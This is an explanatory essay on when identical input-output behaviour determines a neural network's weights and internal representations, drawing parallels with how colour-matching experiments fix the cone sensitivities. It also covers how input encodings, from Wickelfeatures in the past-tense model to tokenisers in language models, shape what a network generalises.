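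But Grillo and Montúfar also found that many of the same architectures have whole regions of weights that the function does not determine, even though removing any neuron would change the function. Their construction uses two neurons in the last hidden layer that are active for every input. Because these neurons never switch off, they act linearly, and other weighted sums can replace the ones they compute. Suppose the previous layer supplies two non-negative quantities, a and b, and the network has to output both. One version stores a and b. Another stores u = 2a + b and v = a + 2b, and its readout recovers a as (2u − v)/3 and b as (2v − u)/3. Each version needs both neurons.

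Researchers do not yet know how much of the space of possible weights falls into each kind of region, or what they could learn from a finite set of inputs.

A later layer can also hide a crease from the output. Take a first-layer neuron that computes ReLU(x) and a second-layer neuron that subtracts 2 from its activity and applies ReLU again. The result is ReLU(x − 2). The first neuron's crease is at x = 0, where the second neuron is off, so it doesn't appear in the output. A first neuron that computes ReLU(x + 1), followed by a second that subtracts 3, gives the same result with the hidden crease at x = −1. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, show that in networks with two hidden layers, the input-output function fixes a first-layer crease if some second-layer neuron is active somewhere along it. This holds for typical weights with at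 least two inputs and two first-layer neurons. They also construct networks in which every pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable on its own but the complete network is not.

### Recovering a network from queries

*Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that works with ordinary measured outputs. It trains networks, called students, to imitate the unknown network, called the teacher. Training usually gets stuck when the student is the same size as the teacher. For one teacher with four inputs and four hidden neurons, none of 20 same-sized students matched it exactly.

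Their method therefore makes the students wider than the teacher, typically by a factor of four, which makes a close match much easier to reach. It then works as follows:

1. Send the teacher many inputs and record its numerical outputs. The name of the top category alone is not enough.
2. Train several wide students on these pairs from different random starting weights.
3. Group the first-layer neurons of all the students by their incoming weights. A student can match the teacher exactly only if it contains at least one copy of every teacher neuron, so the copies recur from student to student, while the surplus neurons point in arbitrary directions.
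4. Keep the large, tight groups, merge each into one neuron, and repeat for the next layer.
5. Adjust all the weights together on the original data.

Martinelli and colleagues tested the method on 150 small artificial teacher networks designed to be hard to imitate. It recovered 118 of them, 111 with the exact number of neurons and seven with up to four too many.

They then tried 15 networks with one hidden layer of 64 to 256 neurons, trained on images of digits, clothing or everyday objects. The recovered weights pointed in almost exactly the right directions in every case, but the estimated layer sizes were less accurate. Ten were within 8 per cent of the true size, three were 11 to 17 per cent too large, and one was 28 per cent too large. The worst estimate, for a ReLU network with 64 neurons, was nearly twice the true size. Five of the 15 estimates were therefore more than 10 per cent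 too large, although the paper's abstract puts the excess below 10 per cent.

The inputs need not come from the teacher's own training data. Pictures of clothing worked about as well as pictures of digits for recovering a network trained on digits, though Martinelli and colleagues doubt that arbitrary inputs would work. The method also requires knowing the teacher's number of layers and activation function.

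The method is meant to recover the smallest network that computes the function, which is analogous to the minimal automaton in the Myhill-Nerode theorem. If the teacher contained two copies of a neuron, the method would merge them into one. Training readily produced such copies in the students, some of which had up to eight times as many neurons as the teacher and still computed nearly the same function.

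### Equal functions in redundant networks

In a network with linear layers the freedom is much greater, because the readout can cancel any invertible remixing of the hidden states, as it did in the adding networks. If W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer, W₂ the readout weights and G the remixing, then

(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁) = W₂W₁.

For example, a network might receive an object's size and brightness and have to report the size. One hidden unit holds g × size and the other holds k × brightness. The readout divides the first by g and ignores the second, so the network reports the size correctly for any nonzero g and any k. In the hidden layer, two objects that differ only by 1 in size are |g| apart, and two that differ only by 1 in brightness are |k| apart. Depending on g and k, the hidden layer may therefore seem to be organised by size, by brightness or by both.

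Braun and colleagues worked out every solution of this kind for networks with one linear hidden layer and sorted them by what happens to their similarity matrix. This matrix is HᵀH, where H holds the hidden states. It records the dot product of the hidden states for each pair of inputs, and all the distances between hidden states follow from it. Remixing the hidden states by G changes the matrix to HᵀGᵀGH. In some families of solutions G is almost free, so the matrix depends on which weights the network happens to have, and they call these representations task-agnostic. In other families G can only rotate or reflect the hidden states, so GᵀG is the identity matrix. The training data then determine the similarity matrix completely, and the representation is task-specific.

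In the task-specific families, the network solves the task while minimising one of two quantities. The first is the sum of all squared weights. In the example this is g² + k² + 1/g², which is smallest when g is 1 or −1 and k is 0. A network that minimises this sum therefore stores the size and drops the brightness, so its hidden distances reflect the task. The second quantity is the squared activity of the hidden units plus the squared readout weights. Minimising one quantity generally gives a different similarity matrix from minimising the other, even when the two networks compute the same function.

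Braun and colleagues showed how loosely constrained the task-agnostic solutions are, using a network that places items in a hierarchy of categories. They chose weights that arranged the items' hidden states in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's answers. They also took a ReLU network of 1,024 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits and reshaped its activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, while keeping the category it assigned to every training image. Keeping only the category is a weaker requirement than keeping the exact output, but they could also scramble the similarity matrix without changing the output at all.

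This freedom undermines three common methods of analysis:

- **Predicting one system's activity from another's by linear regression.** The score depended mainly on whether the representations were task-agnostic or task-specific, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function. Task-agnostic states hold extra information about the input, so they predict other states well even across different functions.
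- **Comparing similarity matrices.** When at least one of the networks was task-agnostic, the correlation rose and fell unpredictably as the weights wandered among solutions with the same function. Between task-specific networks it stayed constant.
- **Decoding.** A linear decoder fitted to the hidden states at one moment soon failed as the weights wandered, although the output never changed. Neuroscientists see activity patterns drift in animals whose behaviour is stable, and this is one possible explanation.

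Requiring resistance to noise in the weights forces a network into the task-specific group. Requiring accuracy on new data or resistance to noise in the inputs does not, because both depend only on the network's input-output function. In the example, suppose the readout weight that should ignore brightness drifts from 0 to 0.1. The output is then wrong by 0.1 × k × brightness, so the error is smallest when k = 0. Braun and colleagues proved the general result for linear networks and found a similar pattern in ReLU networks, where most ways of adding surplus structure made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights. Duplicated neurons did less harm because their errors partly averaged out.

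Brains have noisy synapses, and engineers often train networks with a penalty on large weights, so there is some reason to expect task-specific representations in both. But that expectation rests on knowledge of the system's noise or training, because a network with task-specific representations and one without them can give identical responses to every stimulus.

### Two organisations of one picture

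The two networks that draw the same skull raise the same problem in a nonlinear setting. Kumar and colleagues describe the conventionally trained network's representation as fractured, meaning that information that belongs together is split into separate, redundant pieces, and entangled, meaning that behaviours that ought to be independent affect one another. They challenge what they call representational optimism, the belief that internal representations improve as networks grow and perform better. The skull networks show that a network can perform well even when its representation is poorly organised.

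*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) builds on this work and restates it in terms of equivalence classes. The class of networks that agree on observed outputs is large, and it shrinks if the networks must also respond alike to interventions on their internal parts. Networks with fractured and entangled representations belong with orderly networks in the larger class but not in the smaller one, because their outputs match but their responses to intervention differ. This clarifies what kind of evidence would distinguish them from orderly networks, but the paper adds no new measurements of how often such representations occur.

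The skull networks do not contradict the uniqueness theorems, which apply to networks that have the same activation function, meet the conditions on their weights and agree exactly at every real-valued position. A picture gives a network's output only at the positions of its pixels.

### The last hidden layer

Language models and image classifiers usually end with a linear readout, which turns the last hidden state into a score for each possible answer. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that two models with identical scores must have closely related last hidden states, however much they differ otherwise.

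Write h(x) for the final state of one model for input x and W for its readout matrix, and h′(x) and W′ for those of the other. Identical scores mean that

W′h′(x) = Wh(x) for every input x.

If the two final states have the same number of dimensions and each readout uses all of them, any change in a final state changes at least one score. Some matrix P then undoes W′, and multiplying both sides of W′h′(x) = Wh(x) by P gives h′(x) = PWh(x). The second model's states are therefore a linear function of the first's. By the same argument, the first model's states are a linear function of the second's, so if the states h(x) together span every dimension, the function is invertible. If the readouts also add a constant to each score, the states may differ by a shift as well, and an invertible linear transformation combined with a shift is called an invertible affine map.

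Linear probes can therefore recover the same information from the final layers of both models. Distances between inputs can still differ, because an affine map can stretch one direction by a factor of a hundred and leave the rest unchanged. Two inputs that are close together in one model may be far apart in the other.

The condition on the readout matters. The network that reports size has two hidden units but only one output, and its readout ignores the second unit, which could therefore hold the brightness, the square of the brightness or nothing. No affine map connects all these cases. Large language models have many more tokens than dimensions in their final state, so their readouts can at least in principle use every dimension.

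Lee and Kondor also moved safety monitors, which are probes of a model's internal activity, from the language model Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without any labelled examples from Mistral. They did this by aligning only the directions in the two models that the probes could detect. The experiment shows that the idea is useful even when two models' outputs are not identical, but for the same reason it does not test the theorem itself.

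### Earlier layers

Equal outputs constrain earlier layers much less, because many nonlinear steps may separate an earlier layer from the scores. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, prove an approximate result. They consider repeated trainings of one model that all reach the best possible solution and end with the same outputs. If the later layers roughly preserve distances, the states at an earlier layer must agree across trainings up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of at most

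ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ.

Here c and Δ are constants that do not depend on the model. L measures how much the later layers distort distances, which they locally stretch or shrink by a factor of at most 1 + L. The error is 0 when L is 0, but it rises steeply, reaching 0.14cΔ at a distortion of 1 per cent and 0.46cΔ at 10 per cent. If the later layers discard information, as a classifier does when it gives the same answer to many different pictures, they shrink some distances to zero and the bound no longer applies.

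Nelson and colleagues admit that the distortion is hard to measure in practice, though several common training techniques reduce it. They remove the remaining rotation by assuming that the underlying components of the hidden state vary independently. Independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, can then find those components, up to order and sign. They report that this makes separately trained models line up more closely. The method gives every training run the same coordinates, but these match real causes in the world only if the process that produced the data meets further conditions.

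### Nearly equal outputs

All the exact results assume that two models' outputs agree perfectly, but the outputs of separately trained models never do. Researchers usually measure the gap with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, weighted by the first model's probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's for each possible answer. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen et al., 2025) shows that this divergence can be arbitrarily close to zero while the models' final states remain dissimilar.

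In their proof, both models become increasingly confident in the same top answer. Suppose there are three possible answers and two inputs. Model A gives the scores (10, 0, −5) for both inputs. Model B gives (10, 0, −5) for the first input and (10, −5, 0) for the second. On the second input, both models give the top answer a probability of more than 99.99 per cent and disagree only about which of the two very unlikely answers ranks second. The KL divergence between their outputs on that input is about 0.0002. If the readouts use every dimension, A has the same final state for both inputs and B has two different ones. No function can map A's states to B's, because it would have to send one state to two different states.

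Doubling all the scores moves B's two sets of scores twice as far apart, but it also makes the unlikely answers so improbable that the divergence falls to about 0.00000002.

Lee and Kondor prove that approximate agreement does force approximate alignment, but they measure agreement by comparing the models' scores rather than by KL divergence. B's swap of 0 and −5 is a large difference in scores. It barely affects the KL divergence, which compares probabilities and gives almost no weight to answers to which both models assign low probability. Even for scores, the guarantee depends on the readout. If the readout multiplies some direction by only 0.01, two states can be one unit apart in that direction and their scores will differ by only 0.01. Nielsen and colleagues also define another distance between models, under which close models do have similar final states.

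### Why both groups of results hold

The table sets out how much freedom remains in each case if the outputs agree exactly on every relevant input.

| Part of the network | Main condition | Freedom that remains | Relative distances fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, tanh | No duplicate or unused neurons, no simple weight ratios | Order and sign of neurons | Yes |
| All layers, ReLU | Weights lie in an identifiable region | Order and positive scale of neurons | No |
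| Linear hidden layer | None | Any invertible remixing, plus unused directions | No |
| Linear hidden layer | Lowest total squared weights | Rotation and reflection | Yes |
| Final hidden layer | Linear readout uses every direction | Invertible affine map | No |
| Earlier layers | Later layers nearly preserve distances | Rotation, reflection and shift, plus an error | Roughly |

Redundancy explains most of the contrast. Weights drawn at random would almost always satisfy the conditions of the tanh theorem. But Martinelli and colleagues found that wide student networks develop many duplicate neurons and neurons that cancel each other out during training, which the conditions exclude. The theorem also applies only to pairs of networks that both meet its conditions, so it cannot rule out a network with redundant neurons that computes the same function. An experimenter who recovers a set of weights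 without redundancy has therefore found the real ones only if the real network has no redundant neurons.

Linear networks fall outside the tanh theorem for a different reason. The curve in the activation function lets input-output tests identify individual neurons, and a linear network has no such curve. A tanh network is nearly linear if the experimenter uses only weak stimuli. For a total input of 0.1, tanh(x/2) is 0.04996, and a straight line would give 0.05. If the measurements are accurate to only 1 per cent, the network is indistinguishable from a linear one over that range, and its hidden states can again be remixed just as freely. Stronger stimuli or more precise measurements would remove that freedom.

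The choice of inputs matters more for ReLU networks than for tanh networks. A tanh network's exact outputs over a small range of inputs determine its function everywhere, but a small range may lie within one linear piece of a ReLU network's function and contain no crease. In Martinelli and colleagues' experiments, the student networks sometimes had neurons whose creases lay outside the data. Such a neuron is either linear or silent within the data, so only an input from outside the data could show where it switches.

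The weight-recovery theorems fit language models poorly because token sequences don't form a continuous range of inputs over which to trace a crease or extend a function to complex numbers. The final-layer theorem doesn't require a continuous range. It holds for any set of inputs whose final states span every dimension, provided that the scores agree and the readout uses every direction. A researcher with exact scores could therefore conclude that two language models hold the same linearly readable information in their last layer, but not that the distances between their final states match or that they computed the information in the same way.

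## Colour matching and the unknown sensitivities of the cones

Human colour vision has the same ambiguity as a network with a linear hidden layer. Tests of which lights look alike determine the sensitivities of the eye's cones only up to an invertible linear transformation. Researchers know exactly how much ambiguity this leaves, and they took more than a century to find evidence that removes nearly all of it.

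### The matching experiment

In daylight, colour vision depends on three types of cone cell in the retina, which are most sensitive to long (L), middle (M) and short (S) wavelengths. A light's wavelength affects the chance that a cone absorbs each photon, but every absorbed photon has the same effect. Brainard and Stockman, in *Colorimetry*, point out that a single cone is therefore colour blind. It can respond identically to a dim light that it absorbs well and a brighter light that it absorbs poorly.

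In a matching experiment, a volunteer looks at a small disc divided into two halves. One half shows a test light of a single wavelength, and the other shows a mixture of three fixed lights, the primaries. In measurements that W. S. Stiles and J. M. Burch published in 1959, the primaries were red (645 nanometres), green (526) and blue (444). The volunteer adjusts the intensities of the primaries until the halves look the same. At most wavelengths this works only if one primary is added to the test light instead, and the experimenter then records its intensity as a negative number. Repeating the match across the spectrum gives three curves, the colour-matching functions r, g and b, which show how much of each primary is needed to match one unit of light at each wavelength.

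Matches are additive to a good approximation. If light A matches B and light C matches D, then A and C together match B and D together. The three curves therefore predict the match for any mixture of wavelengths.

### Nine free coefficients

Let C be a table whose three rows are the sensitivities of the L, M and S cones at 81 wavelengths (every 5 nanometres from 380 to 780), and let s be the energy of a light at those wavelengths. Then C·s consists of three numbers, the excitations of the three cone types. Two lights with different spectra s and s′ match if

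C·s = C·s′.

Now take any invertible 3-by-3 matrix Q. Multiplying both sides by Q gives

Q·C·s = Q·C·s′,

and multiplying by the inverse of Q leads back to the original equation. An eye with the sensitivities Q·C would therefore make exactly the same matches as an eye with the sensitivities C.

Colour matches show which differences s − s′ are invisible, and these fill 78 of the 81 dimensions. Any curve consistent with the matches must give zero for all of these differences, so it must lie in the remaining three dimensions and be a weighted sum of the L, M and S curves. Matching therefore reveals a three-dimensional space of curves but not which three curves in it belong to the cones. Brain-imaging models that describe responses as weighted sums of channels have the same ambiguity.

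Three of the nine coefficients in the matrix Q only set the scales of the curves, and the other six affect their shapes. The functions r, g and b are one possible choice of Q·C, but they can't be cone sensitivities because each is negative somewhere in the spectrum, and a cone cannot absorb a negative number of photons. Requiring the curves to be non-negative rules out many choices of Q but leaves infinitely many. For example, the curves L + M, L + 2M and S are never negative and predict the same matches as L, M and S.

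### Opponent signals

In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Ewald Hering proposed that the eye codes colour in opposing pairs, red against green and yellow against blue. A simple version replaces the cone signals L, M and S with L + M, L − M and S. This Q is invertible because it leaves S unchanged and mixes L and M in the same way that the mixing network mixed its two numbers.

| Light | L, M, S | L + M, L − M, S |
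|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 4, 1 | 10, 2, 1 |
| B | 5, 5, 1 | 10, 0, 1 |
| C | 6, 4, 3 | 10, 2, 3 |

Any light that matches A has the same three cone signals and the same three opponent signals as A, so no matching experiment can distinguish an observer with opponent signals from one without them. The distances between lights, however, depend on which signals are used to calculate them. A is 1.41 from B and 2 from C using cone signals, but 2 from both using opponent signals.

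This ambiguity mattered little in practice. Wandell, Goossens and Brainard (2024), in *Deriving the cone fundamentals*, point out that James Clerk Maxwell's nineteenth-century matching data would still have been useful for colour photography even if the cone pigments themselves had been opponent. A photograph only has to match the original scene, so the people producing it don't need to know how the eye codes the match.

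### What hue cancellation added

In the 1950s, Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson asked people what lights looked like instead of whether two lights looked the same. York University's *Hue Cancellation Method* explains that red and green light together look yellow, never reddish green, and that yellow and blue together look white, so the two hues in each pair seem to cancel. Each observer first chose a pure red, green, yellow and blue. The experimenters then showed a light of a single wavelength, and the observer added one of the pure hues until its opposite disappeared. For example, if the light was bluish green, the observer added yellow until no blue was left, and the amount of yellow measured how blue the light had looked.

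If the red-green signal is a weighted sum of the cone signals, these measurements determine that sum up to a scale factor, which colour matching alone cannot do. Under this assumption, a mixture of two lights that each look neither reddish nor greenish should also look neither, and experiments have confirmed this.

Hue cancellation only shows where an opponent signal is zero. If the signal were (L − M)³ instead of L − M, it would be zero for the same lights, and the observer would add the same amounts. The method also assumes that people can judge reliably when a hue has gone. Even if they can, the brain might keep the L, M and S signals separate and compute the opponent signal only when the person makes the judgement. Recordings from retinal cells provide better evidence that opponent coding starts early, because they show that some of these cells combine signals from different cones in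 an opponent way.

The weights are still disputed. *A new transformation of cone responses to opponent color responses* (Pridmore, 2021) gives the usual scheme as L − M for red-green and (L + M) − S for yellow-blue, and proposes (S + L) − M and L − S instead. With L + M added as a third signal, both schemes are invertible remixings of the cone signals, so they predict the same matches. Pridmore's main evidence is that published cone curves and published cancellation curves for yellow, green and blue peak at wavelengths that agree on average to within about 3 nanometres. This is weak evidence about how the cones are connected, because different weighted sums can peak at the same wavelength. Brainard and Stockman accept the basic idea of opponent processing but report that there is no general agreement on how the cone signals combine.

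### König's hypothesis

The evidence that determined the cone sensitivity curves came from dichromats, people with a form of colour blindness who need only two primaries to match any light. In the 1880s, Arthur König and Conrad Dieterici developed the hypothesis that a dichromat lacks one type of cone and that the other two are normal. Protanopes lack L cones, deuteranopes lack M cones and tritanopes lack S cones.

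Suppose an analyst has only the opponent description p = L + M, q = L − M and S, and doesn't know how p and q relate to the cones. Protanopes lack L cones, so they confuse lights that differ only in L. Raising L by 1 raises both p and q by 1, so the analyst finds that protanopes cannot see changes in the direction (1, 1, 0) in the coordinates (p, q, S). Tritanopes, who lack S cones, cannot see changes in the direction (0, 0, 1). Both groups have M cones, so the M response must stay constant along both directions. The only weighted sums of p, q and S that do so are multiples of p − q, which equals 2M. The other two pairs of dichromats identify L and S in the same way.

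Apart from the scale of each cone's sensitivity curve, colour matching leaves six numbers undetermined. Each type of dichromat gives one direction in three-dimensional space, which two numbers specify, so the three types together give six.

The result depends on the hypothesis being correct. On a rival account, deuteranopes have all three pigments, but nerve connections merge some of the signals. If the L and M signals merged by simple addition, a deuteranope's vision would depend on L + M and S, and an analyst who trusted König would mistake L + M for the L curve. The deuteranope's matches could not reveal the mistake. In the 1960s, William Rushton obtained direct evidence from the retinas of living people that protanopes lack the long-wave pigment and deuteranopes the middle-wave one.

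Even then, researchers could not agree on the L curve. *In search of the elusive long-wave fundamental* (Alpern, Bastian and Moeller, 1982) listed four rival estimates published since Rushton's work. Alpern and his colleagues measured 11 deuteranopes, who differed so much that almost every proposed curve fitted at least one of them tolerably well, but four of them fitted none of the curves well. They suggested that the long-wave pigment itself varies from person to person.

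### Dichromats of known genotype

Genetics later supported that suggestion. The genes for the L and M pigments lie next to each other on the X chromosome and are very similar. They often exchange segments, producing hybrid genes, some of which make pigments with sensitivities between those of normal L and M cones. Someone with one of these pigments may need only two primaries, but König's hypothesis does not hold for them. The normal L pigment also has two common versions, which differ in a single amino acid and have peak sensitivities about 2.7 nanometres apart.

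In *The spectral sensitivities of the middle- and long-wavelength-sensitive cones derived from measurements*, Stockman and Sharpe (2000) therefore used only dichromats whose genes they knew: nine protanopes and 20 deuteranopes. All nine protanopes carried a hybrid gene, but its pigment is practically indistinguishable from the normal M pigment. Fifteen of the deuteranopes had one version of the L pigment and five had the other.

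In these people, researchers could measure one cone type on its own. A reference light of 560 nanometres alternated with a test light, usually 25 times a second, and the volunteer adjusted the intensity of the test light until the flicker disappeared or was as weak as possible. A violet background stopped the S cones and the rods (the receptors for night vision) from contributing. Only one type of cone could then detect the flicker, so it was weakest when both lights excited that type equally. The intensity of the test light at that setting therefore gave the cone's sensitivity at that wavelength.

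Stockman and Sharpe then looked for the weighted sums of r, g and b that best fitted these measurements. They allowed for individual differences in the lens and in the macular pigment, a yellow filter in front of the central retina. The fitted M curve typically differed from the protanope data by about 5 per cent. They averaged the weights for the two versions of the L pigment in the ratio 56 to 44, their estimate of how common each is among white men. They then transferred the results to the 1959 matching functions, which came from 49 people with normal colour vision.

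As a check, they predicted the colour matches made by people without working S cones. Some of these people were tritanopes, and others had normal vision but were made temporarily tritanopic by an intense short-wavelength light.

| Light to be matched (nm) | Average match (nm) | Predicted match (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| 405.8 | 556.9 | 556.1 |
| 436.5 | 495.1 | 493.8 |
| 438.4 | 491.2 | 490.5 |

Predictions from a widely used set of curves from 1975 were off by 12.5, 5.3 and 5.7 nanometres for the same three matches. The comparison is good evidence that the new L and M curves are correct as a pair, but it does not test them separately. Two lights match for a tritanope when they have equal L values and equal M values, which is true exactly when their values of L + M and L − M are equal, so those two combinations would predict the same matches. The evidence that the L curve contains no trace of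 M comes from the deuteranopes and their genes.

### The international standard

The International Commission on Illumination (CIE), which sets standards for light and colour, adopted these curves. CIE's *Fundamental chromaticity diagram with physiological axes* (2006) starts from the 1959 matching functions and applies König's hypothesis. Stockman and Rider (2023), in *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities*, give the transformation, which to four decimal places is

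L = 2.8462 r + 11.0925 g + b
M = 0.1689 r + 8.2659 g + b
S = 0 r + 0.0106 g + b.

The coefficients in each row are the relative sensitivities of one cone type to the red, green and blue primaries. L cones are about four times as sensitive to the green primary as to the red one, and M cones about 49 times. The S-cone coefficient for red is assumed to be zero because S cones hardly respond to red light, so only five coefficients had to come from measurements.

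The coefficient of b is set to 1 in every row because the scale of each curve is still unknown. The larger coefficient of g for L cones (11.0925, compared with 8.2659 for M cones) therefore does not show that L cones are more sensitive to green light. Distances between lights also depend on the chosen scales, so the standard does not determine the representational geometry of the cone signals.

### Using dichromats' matches alone

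König's method expresses the lights that dichromats confuse in terms of the matches made by people with normal vision. Wandell and colleagues found a method that doesn't need those matches. A protanope's two colour-matching functions are weighted sums of the M and S curves, and a tritanope's are weighted sums of L and M. If we treat each curve as a point in a space with one dimension per wavelength, each person's functions define a plane through the origin. The M curve lies in both planes, so the line where they meet gives the M curve up to scale. Changing the primaries changes the functions but not the plane, so the experimenters can use different primaries for each person and don't need to know what they were.

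In three dimensions, two planes through the origin always meet in a line, but in 81 dimensions they usually meet only at the origin. So if the planes of two types of dichromat nearly share a line, that is evidence that the two types share a cone.

Wandell and colleagues tried the method on averages of dichromats' matches from the 1930s and 1950s. Over most of the spectrum, the results agreed with the standard to within about 0.1 log unit, or 26 per cent. The volunteers were not genetically tested, so some may have had hybrid pigments. Wandell and colleagues thought the deuteranopes' blue matching function contained an error, so they replaced it with the protanopes'. This put the same curve in both planes and guaranteed that they would meet there, so the S curve is a weaker test of the method than the L and M curves. They present the work as a demonstration and do not claim to improve on the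 standard.

### The cones of one person

The standard describes an average observer, so the ambiguity remains for anyone whose eyes differ from the average. Andersen, Finlayson and Connah (2016), in *Estimating Individual Cone Fundamentals from their Color Matching Functions*, removed it by assuming that people have the same cone pigments and differ only in how the lens and macular pigment filter light. They argue that one person's matches then determine all nine coefficients. Moving the L and M peaks by equal amounts in opposite directions is known to have little effect on which lights match, but their assumption excludes such shifts.

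A newer method allows those peaks to move. Stockman's *Colour matching functions (and individual differences)* describes an experiment in which people match a white light using 11 different sets of three coloured lamps. Each type of cone should respond equally to all 11 mixtures. A computer searches for the lens density, macular density, pigment densities and peak positions that come closest to this result. Most remixings of the cone curves do not correspond to any setting of these few quantities, so the model of the eye rules them out, as König did using data from dichromats.

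Stockman and colleagues have used the method on 51 young adults and have begun testing people with colour deficiencies. For one person with a severe red-green deficiency, the best fit moved the M peak about 20 nanometres towards the L peak, which is normally about 22 nanometres away.

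## How a system's input format shapes its behaviour

Engineers who build a neural network choose its input encoding, so they don't have to infer it from behaviour, as colour scientists did for the eye. They can still mistake the encoding's effects for something the network has learned, because the encoding helps determine how the network responds to inputs that were not in its training data.

### One lesson about the number 3

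A linear unit returns a weighted sum of five signals. Suppose we train it on one example, that the number 3 should give 1, and then test it on the numbers 1 to 5. Many sets of weights fit a single example, so the unit's outputs also depend on which set training produces. We assume it produces the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does here if all the weights start at zero.

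We could write the number k as k ones followed by zeros, so that 3 becomes 11100, or give each number its own input line, so that 3 becomes 00100.

| Input code | Weights after training | Answers for 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| k ones, then zeros | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1, 1 |
| One line per number | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |

The two units have the same architecture and learned the same fact in the same way, but the first seems to have learned that numbers come in order, while the second seems to have memorised one case.

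If x(k) is the code for k, the smallest weights that fit are x(3) divided by x(3)·x(3), so the answer for k is

(x(k)·x(3)) / (x(3)·x(3)).

The numerator counts the ones that the codes for k and 3 have in common. In the first code, the code for 2 has two of the three ones in the code for 3, so the fraction is 2/3. In the second code, no two numbers have any ones in common, so learning about 3 has no effect on the other numbers.

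Suppose we keep one line per number but add a fixed first layer of five hidden units. The first switches on for any number from 1 up, the second for any number from 2 up, and so on, so the number 3 produces the hidden state 11100. If we train only the weights after this layer, the answers are 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1, 1 again. Conversely, a fixed layer that subtracts each input signal from the one before it turns 11100 into 00100, and the answers go back to 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.

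An experimenter who only types in numbers and reads the answers therefore cannot tell whether the ordering is in the input code or in a hidden layer. Someone who can control the five input lines directly can tell by switching on only the second, which gives 1/3 in the system with the ordered input code and 2/3 in the system with the extra layer.

### The past-tense model

A famous dispute in cognitive science was partly about this problem. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a network that turned English verb stems into past tenses, such as "walk" into "walked" and "sing" into "sang". It contained no explicit rules, yet it could add the regular ending to verbs it had not been trained on. Rumelhart and McClelland took this as evidence that children could learn the past tense without learning a rule.

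The network had a fixed number of inputs, but words vary in length. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore broke each word into overlapping triples of sounds, called Wickelphones after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren. With # for the edge of a word, "sing" becomes #si, siŋ and iŋ#. English has tens of thousands of possible triples, so they replaced the sounds with features such as "voiced" or "vowel" and called the resulting triples Wickelfeatures. The unit for "unvoiced sound, vowel, voiced sound" is active for both "come" and "pin".

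They used ten features in four groups, of three, two, three and two. In each input unit, the middle position could hold any of the ten features. The outer positions held either two features from the same group, which allows 9 + 4 + 9 + 4 = 26 pairs, or one feature and a word edge, which allows 20 more. There were therefore 10 × 46 = 460 input units, 200 of which described the beginning or end of a word. Another 460 units coded the output. There was no hidden layer, so training had to set 460 × 460 = 211,600 weights.

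Seidenberg and Plaut recount that the chapter drew three long critiques in a single issue of the journal *Cognition*. In one of them, Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever argued that much of what Rumelhart and McClelland credited to learning came from the coding. They called such aids TRICS, for "the representations it crucially supposes". For example, the regular past-tense ending sounds like "t" after most unvoiced sounds ("walked") and like "d" after most voiced ones ("played"). A code with units for voicing at the end of a word already represents the feature that determines the ending. What the network learns from "walk" then carries over to "park" because their codes overlap in those units, just as the lesson about 3 carried over to 2.

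Pinker and Prince showed that the coding also lost information. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight", but both words contain the same set of triples. "Slit" and "silt" sound alike to us but have no triple in common. The network could learn to reverse every word as easily as to copy it, because it only had to link each triple to its mirror image. No known language forms words by reversing them. Because the code recorded only sound, the network could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses.

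The network also performed poorly, giving "membled" as the past tense of "mail". People readily add the regular ending to odd-sounding invented verbs such as "ploamph", but the network was much less reliable at this with words unlike those in its training.

Pinker and Prince suggested that their theoretical objections would apply to any neural network. MacWhinney and Leinbach (1991), in *Implementations are not conceptualizations*, answered both critiques with a revised model that gave each sound a slot in a template of syllables instead of using Wickelfeatures. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) used networks for the same task that read a word one sound at a time, which preserves the order of the sounds without triples. These networks did well enough that most of the criticisms no longer applied.

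Many of the faults therefore belonged to one model, not to neural networks in general. But the later models changed the architecture and other things as well as the coding, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from the coding. Their success also doesn't settle whether people use rules, because a system with rules could produce the same past tenses.

### Different codings, similar geometry

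Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell reported in 2000 that input coding can matter much less than the number example suggests. They trained networks to sort colour samples into five named colours, varying the input coding and the number of hidden units. They then correlated the distances between hidden states in one network with the corresponding distances in another. Networks with different codings developed similar representational geometry.

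The two results differ because the networks were trained differently. The unit in the number example was trained on one number, so only the code could determine its answers for the other four. Laakso and Cottrell's networks learned the category of many samples across all five colours. Training pushed samples of the same colour towards the same output, however they were encoded in the input.

Similar distances still don't show that two networks work the same way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers have drawn wrong conclusions about mechanism from such comparisons, especially for complex stimuli. For example, if the large objects in a test are also the bright ones, a network that stores size and one that stores brightness will have similar distances.

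### Letters inside tokens

Language models use something close to the code with one line per number. A tokeniser, a program that runs before the network, cuts text into pieces from a fixed list and passes on each piece's position in the list. The network uses that position to look up a vector in a table. The list position of "berry" does not show that the word contains two r's, and the positions of 147 and 148 do not show that these numbers are consecutive. The vectors in the table can supply this information, as the extra layer did in the number example, but training has to put it there.

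*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added each token's letters and their positions to the token's vector. When prompted for the number of r's in "strawberry", the ordinary model answered 2 and the modified one answered 3. On a larger test, the change improved letter counting by 14.8 per cent and naming the letter at a given position by 5.9 per cent. It did not enable the model to spell words backwards, so the lack of letter information in the input is only part of the difficulty.

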